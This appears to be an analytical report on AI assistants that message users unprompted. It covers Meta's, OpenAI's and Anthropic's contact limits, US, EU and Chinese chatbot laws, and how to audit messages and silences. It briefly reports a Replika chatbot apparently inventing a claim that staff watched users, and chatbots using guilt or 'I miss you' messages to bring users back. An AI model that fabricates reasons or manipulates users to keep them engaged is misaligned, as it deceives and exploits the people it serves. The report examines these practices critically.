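A list of permitted triggers gives finer control. A user could allow messages about cancelled flights and forbid messages about sales. But the permitted triggers often depend on which apps the user has connected, and an inbox connected for flight news also contains advertisements, letters of condolence and test results. A narrow list leaves out events that nobody thought of. The television buyer, for example, would not have listed price cuts on things they already owned.

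OpenAI wants its assistants to catch such events. Simo, an executive at the company, argues in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that the real breakthrough will come when assistants understand people's goals and help without waiting for a prompt, as the best human assistants do. But a goal is a much looser trigger than an event. One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that helps build a website for a side business and then keeps looking for customers as the business grows. That goal has no end date, and almost any news could be relevant to it.

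### The model's judgement and the fixed check

Many events that pass the list still don't deserve a message. Somebody who connects an inbox might receive 100 emails a day and need to hear about three of them. Anthropic relies on the model to make this selection in Duet, which it built to decide what needs the user, what can wait and when to ask first. After its morning brief, Duet checks the user's apps every few hours and writes only if something needs attention, according to *Claude Duet Is Anthropic's Answer to Muse, Grok Bot and OpenAI Dots* (Quintet, 2026).

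Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge what is urgent. Some of its mistakes will favor work over personal matters, because Anthropic designed it around work. Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that Duet treats personal errands, such as booking tickets, as less urgent. A user might therefore get a prompt warning about an unpaid invoice but none about concert tickets that are selling out. Checking at intervals also adds a delay. If Duet checks every three hours, an event waits an hour and a half on average before the software looks at it. That is soon enough for an invoice but too late for a meeting that has moved to the next half hour.

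The cost of background checks unintentionally limits unprompted contact. Duet's checks count towards the subscriber's usage limits, so anyone who needs that allowance for other work has a reason to want fewer of them. Cost was also one reason OpenAI first limited dots to its Pro plan, and Ortiz reports that the company credits efficiency improvements for the wider release. As checks get cheaper, companies will need to set limits on contact deliberately.

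Yang's permission check, allow(*t*), can depend on the category of user as well as the hour and the number of messages. OpenAI, for example, restricts dots on its Plus and Pro plans to people aged 18 and over.

Code applies such rules literally. Quiet hours from 21:00 to 08:00 suit an office worker, but they allow a noon message to a night-shift nurse who is asleep. If the software holds messages overnight and releases them all at 08:00, the user gets many at once, some already out of date. Held messages therefore need the same recheck as Yang's scheduled ones. An age limit works only if the software can identify who is using the device, which it may not be able to do on a family tablet.

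A cap on the number of messages can fail because it counts every message equally. If an assistant is limited to two messages a day and sends two jokes in the morning, it can't tell the user about a cancelled flight that afternoon. A company can also stay within the cap by putting nine items in one message. Each cap covers only one product, so someone with three assistants, each limited to three messages a day, can still receive nine.

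Designers can also write limits into the model's instructions. An instruction such as "Don't write late in the evening unless it matters" covers cases that a fixed time rule would miss, but the model may misread it, and nobody can predict exactly when it will apply. To stop Duet from leaking sensitive information, Anthropic instructs the model with a safety prompt and checks each message with a separate classifier. To limit contact, a designer could similarly combine an instruction for doubtful cases with a fixed rule for clear ones.

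### Giving a reason and stopping after silence

Keverenge describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two delivery options with prices. A line such as "Your calendar shows calls until nine" would show the user what data prompted the suggestion, and a button beside it could turn off that trigger without turning off the dot.

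A language model that writes its own reasons for contacting a user may invent them, much as Replika's chatbot apparently invented its claim that staff were watching users through the camera. It is safer for ordinary code to copy the reason from the record of what triggered the message. Private reasons, such as "Your calendar shows an appointment at the fertility clinic", should not appear on a locked phone that a colleague can see.

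A stop rule prevents the software from writing week after week to someone who never answers. The designer has to decide what counts as a reply. If every response counts, a user who types "leave me alone" resets the count of unanswered messages and allows more of them. If only typed answers count, someone who reads the weather warning every morning without replying will soon stop receiving it. If an operator also uses bounded silence, which sets a deadline for contact, the stop rule must take priority over that deadline.

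### Meta's follow-up trial

Meta has tried a rule of this kind. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that the company was training chatbots to send follow-up messages, in a project it called Omni internally. People had created these chatbot characters with AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots without programming. Freelancers at Alignerr, a data-labelling company, evaluated the messages, and Business Insider saw their guidelines.

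Meta's chatbots could message a user first only if the user had sent at least five messages within 14 days, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. They could then send one follow-up, but had to stop if the user did not respond. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that they would stop after one ignored message, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

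Five messages is a low threshold. Someone who asks a film chatbot for a recommendation, turns down two suggestions, accepts the third and says thank you has sent five in a couple of minutes. The rule keeps chatbots from messaging people who opened one by accident. But past activity counts as permission, and nobody asks users whether they want to hear from the chatbot again. The press reports also seem to describe a limit for each chatbot, not for the total number of follow-ups a person receives. If so, someone who had tried ten characters could get ten follow-ups without any character breaking the rule.

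According to guidelines quoted by Engadget, the project was expected to "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". Meta's limits serve that aim fairly well. People who have recently sent five messages are probably more likely to answer than people who have sent one, and a second message to somebody who ignored the first would probably win back few people and annoy many. A company that cared only about retention might therefore have chosen much the same rules. Better evidence of restraint would be a limit that reduced activity on Meta's services, such as no follow-ups to people who already chat for hours every night.

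Retention matters to Meta's income, but the trial was probably a small part of its plans. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that the company expected $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, mostly from revenue-sharing agreements with companies that use its Llama models. Longer chats would still make its platforms more valuable to advertisers. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in the article, thought that good follow-ups could become standard in the industry, but that Meta risked seeming annoying and intrusive.

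The guidelines covered content as well as frequency. A follow-up had to be friendly, stay in character and relate to the earlier conversation, and it had to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had raised them first. This exception is wide enough that the chatbot could message someone in the middle of a meeting about a divorce they mentioned last week. The reviewers worked with simulated messages, so they could judge a message's tone but not whether it would reach a real person at a suitable time.

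In one sample message, the chatbot said it hoped the user had had a pleasant day and asked about new favourite soundtracks. A user could only take this as friendly curiosity, because the message gave no hint that Meta also wanted them back in the app.

Meta confirmed the test but declined to tell Business Insider which features the public could already use, so it is unclear from the reports how many people received a follow-up. Meta's limits on follow-ups were specific to AI Studio characters and would not automatically cover Muse, its newer general assistant, which keeps working in the background on a cloud computer, as dots and Duet do.

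### Safeguards on actions and safeguards on messages

Meta's rules limited messages, while many of OpenAI's safeguards for dots limit actions. When a dot does unrequested research, it uses read-only tools, so it can look through a connected app but not change anything there. Users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. Users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password, and they can watch and redirect a dot's work in progress on a screen called Activity View.

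OpenAI's dinner demonstration shows how little these safeguards restrict contact. The dot uses its read-only tools to read the calendar, then sends a dinner suggestion without asking anyone. After the user picks a meal, it shows the order and waits for approval before placing it. Because the approval comes after the unprompted message, the dot could suggest dinner every night even if the approval step worked perfectly.

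Strict control over a dot's actions can increase contact, because the dot has to message the user whenever it needs approval for background work. A dot with 12 small actions to take in a day may interrupt the user 12 times if every action needs approval, but only once if the user requires approval just for spending money. A cap on messages therefore has to specify what happens to approval requests. The software could collect them into one message at a set hour, but then an action with a deadline might come too late.

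Duet has a similar approval step. According to Quintet, Duet shows the user exactly what it plans to do and waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. "Message" here includes an email that Duet sends to a client on the user's behalf, but it can hardly include Duet's own messages to the user, since asking for approval would itself be such a message.

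The classifier for sensitive information checks a message's content but not its timing or how many messages came before it. The table compares how each of these safeguards would handle an unwanted message sent to the user at 3 a.m.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Would it stop the 3 a.m. message? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only research (dots) | Changes made while nobody is asking | No | Keverenge |
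| Custom Rules (dots) | Actions the user has restricted | Only if writing to the user counts as an action | Keverenge |
| Approval before an order or purchase (dots) | Spending | No | Keverenge; Ortiz |
| Pause (dots) | The whole assistant | Presumably, if the user had paused it beforehand | OpenAI |
| Approval before sending, paying, signing or deleting (Duet) | Actions on the user's behalf | No | Quintet |
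| Classifier for sensitive information (Duet) | What messages contain | Only if the text contained such information | Anthropic |
| Writing only when something needs attention (Duet) | Messages to the user | Only if the model judged that it could wait | Anthropic |
| Five user messages in 14 days (Meta's trial) | Who may receive a follow-up | Only for people who had written less | The Decoder |
| One follow-up, never repeated (Meta's trial) | The number of messages | No, if it was the first | The Decoder; Engadget |

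None of these restricts messages by time of day. Quiet hours are simple to program and would stop the 3 a.m. message regardless of how the model rated it. A buyer comparing assistants could easily assume that a long list of approvals includes quiet hours.

### A contact policy for an 80-year-old

Suppose Walter, who is 80 and lives alone, has a talking companion on his kitchen table. He and his son have chosen three limits. The companion may start at most two conversations a day, it may not start any between 21:00 and 08:00, and it must pause after he has ignored two messages in a row. Conversations that Walter starts don't count. In code, the companion may speak first at time *t* only if

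08:00 ≤ *t* < 21:00, *n* < 2 and *k* < 2

where *n* is the number of conversations it has started that day and *k* is the number of its messages in a row that Walter has ignored. Three events in one week test the three limits.

On Monday the companion greets Walter at 08:30 and at 11:00 recommends a radio programme. He answers both times, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 0. At 16:00 the clinic emails to move his Tuesday appointment from 09:30 to 08:30. Because the companion used its second contact on a recommendation that could have waited, the cap stops it from telling him until 08:00 on Tuesday. That leaves him half an hour for a 40-minute bus ride.

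Raising the cap to three wouldn't help if a third trivial message used the extra contact. A better rule would reserve the second contact, until 18:00, for changes that affect Walter before noon the next day. Ordinary code can identify these from the date and time of the calendar entry, so the rule doesn't rely on the model to judge urgency. The message about the radio programme would then have to wait, and Walter might miss the programme, but that is a much smaller loss.

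On Wednesday Walter answers neither the greeting nor a noon reminder about lunch, so *k* is now 2 and the companion pauses. Pausing is right if he is tired of the companion. But he might instead have flu or a dead hearing aid battery, and then it goes quiet when somebody should check on him.

The policy also doesn't say when the pause ends. If it ended automatically after a day, the companion could go on indefinitely sending two messages that Walter doesn't answer and then pausing for a day. Walter and his son could agree instead that the pause lasts until Walter speaks to the companion or switches it back on, and that the companion notifies his son once that it has paused. Walter should agree to this notification beforehand, because it reveals something about his day. His son can then phone to find out whether Walter didn't answer because he was annoyed or because of a battery problem.

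On Thursday at 23:00 a sensor in the hall detects a heavy impact and then no movement for five minutes. Walter may have fallen, or he may have dropped a suitcase and gone to bed. Under the original policy the companion stays silent because both the quiet hours and the pause are in effect. The quiet hours end at 08:00 but the pause continues, so the companion would not speak in the morning either.

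Emergencies need their own rule, with a short, fixed list of triggers, such as the fall sensor and the smoke alarm, that neither the model nor the marketing department can extend. If the companion could break its limits whenever the model classified something as urgent, it might wake Walter about a parcel, because models misjudge urgency, as Anthropic concedes about Duet. A company could also start describing its "we've missed you" messages as welfare checks.

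For these triggers the companion ignores the hour, the cap and the pause. It turns on a light, says who it is and asks Walter whether he is all right. If he says he is, it stops, and the conversation doesn't count towards *n*. If he doesn't answer within a minute, it phones his son, then a neighbour, then the emergency services. These triggers need their own rule for silence because under the ordinary policy the companion stops when a message goes unanswered.

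The emergency rule will also produce false alarms. Suppose waking Walter for nothing has a penalty of 18, as in the earlier table for a sleeping user, and reaching him after a real fall has a benefit of 1,800. Horvitz's threshold is then 18/1,818, or about 1%, so the companion should speak even if only one alarm in 100 is real. But if Walter has one bad fall a year, sensors that poor would wake him for nothing about twice a week, and he might well unplug them. The formula doesn't account for this risk because it treats each alarm separately. Somebody should therefore review the sensors after two or three false alarms, and move or replace them before Walter loses patience.

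The rule also depends on someone answering at 23:00, so Walter's son has to exempt the companion's calls from the quiet hours on his own phone.

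## What does the law say about chatbots that contact people first?

Companies or users choose most of the limits in the last section. Few laws deal directly with chatbots that write first. The closest is Washington State's House Bill 2225. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

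A law passed by the Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires companies that operate companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor, which it defines as techniques that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. The first of its eight examples is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship".

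Whether a message breaks this rule depends on what it invites the child to do. A notification telling a 14-year-old to come back because a character is there to comfort them would break it. A reminder about tomorrow's maths test would not, even at 3 a.m., because the law sets no quiet hours and no limit on the number of messages.

Another example on the list is simulated distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. Several of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found fit this description. The most effective one, the "one more thing" hook, fits less well because it expresses no distress. A lawyer would have to argue that it discourages the child from taking a break, which is also on the list, or that it prolongs an emotional relationship in some other way.

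### Who is covered and who can sue

In Washington, a chatbot counts as a companion if it gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, even if it isn't sold as a companion. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that such a definition may cover tutors and general assistants. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir emotion.

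ElliQ, the robot in Jan Worrell's home on the Washington coast, probably meets the definition. If so, its operator will have to disclose that it is not human at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours during it. The law does not define when an interaction starts. If every greeting starts one, a robot that starts four conversations a day must disclose this four times a day. But the rule against prompting people to return will not protect Worrell, who is in her eighties.

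That rule applies if the operator "knows" the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", but the law defines neither phrase. Suppose a 15-year-old enters a false birth date and later mentions a ninth-grade teacher. The software has processed the clue, but it is unclear whether the company "knows" the user is a minor. Gluck notes that the law also doesn't authorise any agency to write rules defining "directed to minors".

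A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which both the state attorney general and private individuals can enforce. But private plaintiffs must show an injury to their business or property, so parents would have a clearer claim if a manipulative message led their child to buy a subscription than if it made the child lose sleep.

### How Oregon and California compare

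Oregon enacted its law a week after Washington did, and both laws take effect on the same day. California's Senate Bill 243 has been in force since January 2026. The table compares the Washington law with the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) as originally enacted.

| | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | California SB 243 |
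|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules for minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Operator knows the user is a minor |
| Prompts to return | Reasonable measures against prompting minors to return for emotional support or companionship | No express rule | No rule |
| Break reminders for minors | None, but an hourly reminder that the chatbot is not human | Every three hours | Every three hours |
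| Disclosure to all users that the chatbot is AI | Always | If a reasonable person would think it was human | If a reasonable person would think it was human |
| Reporting | Number of crisis referrals, on the operator's website and in the app | Number of crisis referrals, in a public annual report | Number of crisis referrals, to a state office each year from July 2027 |
| Private lawsuits | Through the Consumer Protection Act | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

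Break reminders do little about repeated contact, because they depend on the length of a continuing interaction. If an app sends a child ten messages a day and each leads to a six-minute chat, the child spends an hour in conversation but may never reach the three-hour mark. Even if accurate, the reports would not show how often a chatbot had written to children unasked, because they count referrals to crisis services.

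Of the three states, only Oregon includes unprompted speech in its definition of a companion chatbot. To meet the definition, a chatbot must, among other things, ask unsolicited questions about emotional topics. A company that removed those questions might escape the whole law, including its crisis rules. The definition also doesn't distinguish between starting a conversation and raising a new subject in an open one, since a question can be unsolicited in either case.

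Oregon requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from giving guilt-inducing responses when a minor says goodbye, and from offering minors rewards meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend. The rule on rewards might cover the in-app currency that Linky and Paradot offer for enabling notifications. The law is unclear on whether ten guilt-inducing replies to one child count as one violation or ten, so the minimum damages could be $1,000 or $10,000.

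An early version of California's SB 243 required reasonable steps to keep a companion chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law omits this wording, which could have covered software that learns to contact the people who answer most.

### Newer laws in California and New York

California legislated on the subject again when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill, although Raine had used its chatbot before his death.

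From 1 July 2027, companion chatbots that admit children must have push notifications switched off by default, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must also have default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings, and nobody can if the child's account has no linked parent account. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, expressing romantic interest or claiming to feel emotion.

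The default on notifications is much closer to a contact permission than Washington's rule is. Ordinary code can enforce it without judging what a message means. But it also blocks useful reminders, and it might not cover other channels. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, summarises the default as "no notifications", while the law itself mentions only push notifications, so emails like Character.AI's and a toy's spoken remarks may fall outside it. The rules on what a chatbot may tell a child could still apply to them.

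Adam's Law also addresses uncertainty about what a company knows by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to everybody. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phone operating systems and app stores will pass on an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, which the developer must request when someone downloads and opens the app. Where no such signal is available, as in a web browser, California's proposed regulations would not accept a birth date typed in by the user. They would allow methods such as estimating age from a face, so better protection may require collecting more data.

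Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors from 1 January 2027, but the new safeguards don't start until July. For six months, neither law will require break reminders for children in California.

Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Large operators must commission an independent audit by 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

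New York took a stricter approach in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The New York State Senate's bill text bars companion chatbots from asking minors "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that New York prohibits such features outright, while most other states require only reasonable measures.

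New York also bars chatbots from using what a minor told them about their health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours earlier. Taken literally, these two rules would prevent a chatbot from checking in with a 16-year-old the morning after they mentioned self-harm. Without a trial of such check-ins, it is unclear whether the rules protect children or deprive some of them of a useful message.

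Congress has not set a national rule. LaCasse writes that states are acting in the absence of federal action, and that 12 of them had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026.

### Are the terms too vague to test?

Critics argue that companies need measurable rules in order to comply. Reason Foundation's testimony on Washington's bill, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), called for testable requirements based on concrete product features. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, and The Business Council (2026), which represents New York employers, opposed New York's bill. The Business Council warned that an earlier version could treat "How can I help you today?" as a forbidden emotional question. Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's final law leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends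 and prohibited behaviour begins.

The objection is persuasive for some terms. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether praise is "excessive", and a company that fears a lawsuit might make its chatbot cold towards a child who needs encouragement. Vagueness can also weaken enforcement, since a company accused of failing to take reasonable measures can argue that whatever it did was reasonable.

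Prompts to return are easier to test, because a researcher could repeat Rauh and colleagues' audit of companion apps with an account registered to a 15-year-old. Some messages would still be borderline, but consumer law has long relied on broad terms such as "unfair", which courts and regulators refine case by case. Legislators can also combine a broad rule with a narrow one, as California does. Its default on push notifications is specific enough for companies to program, and its rules on content cover the messages a parent later allows.

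### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has no specific rule about who starts a conversation. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation.

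Unlike Washington's rule, these bans protect adults, but their harm requirement is hard to meet. A reply that keeps someone in an app for another minute and a half would be very unlikely to meet it, but months of messages that led a man with dementia to spend his savings on a virtual partner might, if a regulator could show that the system had exploited his condition.

The Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure does not explain why a chatbot contacted someone. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty.

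The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally requires companies to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by email or text. A company may write to existing customers about its own products similar to those they have bought without asking first, but every message must give them an easy way to refuse. The directive defines electronic mail broadly enough that some in-app messages may count. It is less clear whether a chatbot message such as "I miss you" is marketing. The words don't advertise anything, but the company may have sent them to bring a paying customer back.

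The European Commission has also worked on a consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act. Its 2025 public consultation covered manipulative and addictive design, which could include messages that press people to return.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like interactive services in December 2025. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a guardian's consent before a provider offered emotional companionship to a minor. It also required providers to help older users name an emergency contact and banned them from simulating those users' relatives. That ban would exclude a doll like Hyodol, which plays a grandchild.

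### Three messages

Suppose a companion chatbot sends phone notifications to three people. An adult who asked for reminders receives "Time for your blood pressure tablet." A 15-year-old who hasn't opened the app for two days receives "I miss you." Another adult, who told the chatbot about sleeping badly, receives "This $40 pillow might help", with a link to a shop that pays the chatbot's operator. The table shows how the rules on chatbots and marketing would probably apply to each message.

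| Law | Medication reminder to an adult | "I miss you" to a 15-year-old | Product suggestion to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, from January 2027 | Allowed | Probably covered, if the operator knows the user's age or the app is directed to minors | No specific rule |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Allowed | Unclear | No specific rule |
| California, from July 2027 | Allowed | Blocked unless a parent has enabled notifications; the wording is a problem even then | No specific rule |
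| New York, from January 2027 | Allowed | Probably banned | No specific rule |
| European Union | Allowed | Banned only if significant harm is likely | May need prior consent |

The reminder is the easy case because the adult asked for it and it isn't selling anything. But the laws give the adult little help if it goes wrong, and they would allow it to be sent at 3 a.m. or shown on a lock screen that others can read.

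How the law treats a notification telling a child "I miss you" depends heavily on the wording of each state's rules. The message doesn't ask the child to return, but tapping it opens the app, so a Washington court could reasonably treat it as a prompt to return for companionship. Oregon's rule about leaving would not apply, because the child never indicated a wish to leave. Oregon does require reasonable measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence, but it lists them as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human, so an operator could argue that nobody was fooled. In California the message appears to claim an emotion, and in New York it looks like an emotional appeal.

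The pillow message could be the most profitable of the three and, if the recipient is an adult, the one American chatbot laws restrict least. General consumer law still prohibits deceptive selling, so the operator could be liable if it hid the payment or invented a benefit. In Europe, the customer exception would probably not apply, because the pillow is another company's product and is unlike a chatbot subscription. If the recipient were 15 and lived in California, Adam's Law would prohibit the operator from using personal information from the chat to target the advertisement. The operator could still show a labelled advertisement based on an interest the child had expressed in that session.

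### Adults whom the rules for minors leave out

Hyodol's line about waiting all day for its owner could breach Washington's rule on manipulative engagement if it reached a 15-year-old, but not if it reached an 84-year-old with dementia, even if she stopped visiting friends because of it. She would still get the protections for users of all ages, mainly a disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. New York's 2025 companion law also requires a crisis protocol and a reminder at least once a day that the user is not talking to a human, according to the New York State Senate.

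A disclosure does little to protect someone who will forget it by the evening. None of the four states' chatbot laws requires an operator to ask an adult's permission before starting conversations, to ask again as the person's memory declines, or to stop when the person seems frightened. Oregon also exempts software that operates solely to support patient or resident care in a facility, so its law might not cover a robot in a care home.

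Legislators have reasons to treat adults differently from children. Age is a clear dividing line, while loneliness and cognitive decline are matters of degree, and a company would have to collect sensitive information to find out which users were affected. Most adults are also entitled to a chatbot that flirts with them or says it misses them, if they want one. A law that treated everyone over 80 as a child would take that choice away from many people who are able to make it.

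Some protections don't require the company to know who is vulnerable. A law could require every companion chatbot to offer quiet hours, an obvious way to stop unprompted messages, and an automatic pause after several go unanswered. An adult who enjoys the messages could keep them by answering or changing the settings, and someone who had forgotten about the settings would still get the pause. The pause would not help someone like Edith, whose frightened replies would keep the messages coming, so somebody who knows her would still need a way to switch them off.

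## How can anyone audit when a system speaks and when it stays silent?

Testers check an ordinary chatbot by sending it a prompt and grading the reply. With software that speaks first, there is no prompt to send, and the behaviour that needs checking may be silence. The test also has to run for days, because a message that reads well on its own may be the sixth that afternoon, and no single message can show whether a daily cap works.

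### Logging the silences

An auditor needs a record of every decision point, including those that ended in silence. Yang's framework for planned messages similarly requires that people be able to inspect pending actions, the reasons for them, wakeups and decisions to stay silent. On the Monday when the clinic moved Walter's appointment and the cap kept his companion quiet, a complete entry might have looked like this.

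| What to log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision point | Monday, 16:00 |
| Trigger | New email from the clinic |
| Data used | The email; Tuesday's calendar |
| Stated reason | Walter has to leave home earlier tomorrow |
| Permission result | Refused: two conversations already started today |
| Message or silence | Silence |
| User's response | None on Monday; at 08:02 on Tuesday, "Why didn't you tell me?" |

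A log of sent messages would have no entry for 16:00. Without the permission result, an auditor couldn't tell whether the model had proposed no message about the email or had proposed one that the cap blocked. Which one happened determines whether the model or the cap needs improvement.

The entry should also record the software version. If the software estimates the probability that the person wants a message, the entry should include both the estimate and the threshold. Without the threshold, an auditor could not tell from the log whether the operator had lowered it for its own benefit.

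The data an assistant uses matters even when it sends nothing. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as proactive assistants in simulated email, calendar and payment apps. In cases where the human judges agreed with its decision, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran about 17 commands on average before staying silent and about 15 before stepping in. An assistant that stays silent may therefore have read just as much of someone's email as one that speaks.

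An auditor needs to check the stated reason separately, since the model may have invented it. One way is to replay the decision with one fact changed. Suppose a companion app wrote to a student, and the log gives an exam the next day as the reason. The auditor removes the exam and runs the decision again several times, since a model's output varies. If the app still writes, the exam wasn't necessary for the message. If the auditor instead changes the renewal date of the student's subscription and the app stops writing, the renewal date affected the decision but was missing from the log.

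### Logs as intimate records

A replay works only if the company has kept the model's input data, which can reveal a lot about a person. With a 30-minute heartbeat, Walter's log would gain 48 entries a day. Together they could show when he gets up, which clinic he attends and how often he ignores the assistant in his kitchen.

Privacy filters can leave gaps in an audit log. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 hours of work by volunteers who let software take a screenshot every second. The researchers excluded sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones, searched the images for names and passwords, and let volunteers delete any image without giving a reason. They acknowledge that this filtering may have biased the data towards less private activities. An audit log with the same filters would have the fewest records where an unwanted message,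 such as a reminder about a medical appointment, can do the most harm.

Deleting a conversation may not remove every copy either. *Ex Machina* (2026), a forensic study of companion apps, examined how investigators could extract message histories and whether they could recover conversations users had deleted.

A company could reduce the risk by keeping different parts of the log for different lengths of time. It might delete the contents of Walter's emails after 30 days but keep the time, type of trigger, permission result and outcome for a year. Auditors could still count messages and silences, but they could replay only recent decisions. Walter should be able to read his log, and he should know if his son can read it too.

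### Six hundred messages and 9,400 silences

Even a complete log can support a misleading claim. Suppose a system reaches 10,000 decision points and an auditor knows what the person wanted at each one.

| | Message wanted | Message not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Silence | 50 | 9,350 | 9,400 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Three percentages summarise the table:

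- Precision is the share of sent messages that people wanted: 150/600, or 25%.
- Recall is the share of needs that the system met: 150/200, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of unneeded moments that drew a false alarm: 450/9,800, or 4.6%.

Three out of four messages were unwanted, yet the company could truthfully advertise that its assistant stays quiet 95% of the time when nobody needs a message. It could also say that 95% of the assistant's decisions were right (9,500 of 10,000), although a program that never spoke would score 98%. Both figures look good because people seldom need a message, so staying silent is an easy and correct choice at nearly every decision point.

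The company could improve its advertised figure without changing any messages. If the software checked twice as often and stayed silent at all 10,000 extra decision points, the false positive rate would fall to 2.3%. Precision would still be 25%, and people would receive the same 450 unwanted messages.

An auditor should therefore also ask how many unwanted messages each person gets. With a 30-minute heartbeat, 30 people generate about 10,000 decision points in a week, and each person would receive about two unwanted messages a day. That daily count is far more useful to a buyer than the 4.6% figure.

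Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because the auditor has to find the 50 missed needs among 9,400 silences. A random sample of 200 silences would contain about one, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. The auditor could examine more of the silences in which the software came close to speaking, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. People could also report each evening what they wished they had heard that day. But if the software never detected the cheaper television and the buyer never learned of it, neither method would find the missed need.

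An auditor needs more than a count of dismissals, because users' responses don't reliably show whether the system should have spoken. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) argues that a credible claim about a proactive assistant should include which events the software observed, how it filtered them, how often it chose to stay silent and what feedback users gave.

### Who decides the right moment in a benchmark?

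A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an agreed method of scoring. Before benchmark makers can score a silence, they must decide whether the moment called for a message, and they have decided this in very different ways.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, introduced ProactiveBench, an early benchmark for proactive assistants. (An unrelated benchmark, *ProactiveBench* (2026), tests whether a model will ask for help when, for example, something blocks its view of an object in a picture.) They recorded people's activity on computers and had language models propose tasks that an assistant might offer to do. Three annotators accepted or rejected each proposal by majority vote, rejecting all of them if the activity implied no need for help. The researchers then trained a model to imitate these judgements and used it to score assistants on 233 recorded events. Under this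 scoring, GPT-4o offered help almost every time it was needed, but 52% of its offers were unwanted. The annotators were judging other people's activity, so they may have missed needs that only the user would recognise.

Later benchmarks have used other sources for the answer. Pei and colleagues describe PROBE, from 2025, as a test of whether an agent can find a problem hidden in a store of documents and choose the right action. The table gives one leading result from each of five benchmarks.

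| Benchmark | What determines the right moment | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveBench, 2024 | A model trained on annotators' votes | GPT-4o: 48% of offers accepted | Lu and colleagues |
| ProAgentBench, February 2026 | When a real person turned to an AI | DeepSeek-V3.2: precision 61%, recall 81% | Tang and colleagues |
| PARE-Bench, April 2026 | Whether a simulated user accepts the offer | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: offers in 13% of turns, 78% accepted | *Proactive Agent Research Environment* |
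| ProEvent, July 2026 | A script of planned events | GPT-5.1: acted at 24% of unneeded moments | Li and colleagues |
| HALO, October 2026 | One human judge per response | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 73% of responses acceptable | Pei and colleagues |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Lu and colleagues' "false alarm" figure is the share of offers that were unwanted, which would be 75% for the system with 600 messages. The "false detection rate" in *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) is the share of moments needing no action at which the software acted anyway, which would be 4.6% for the same system.

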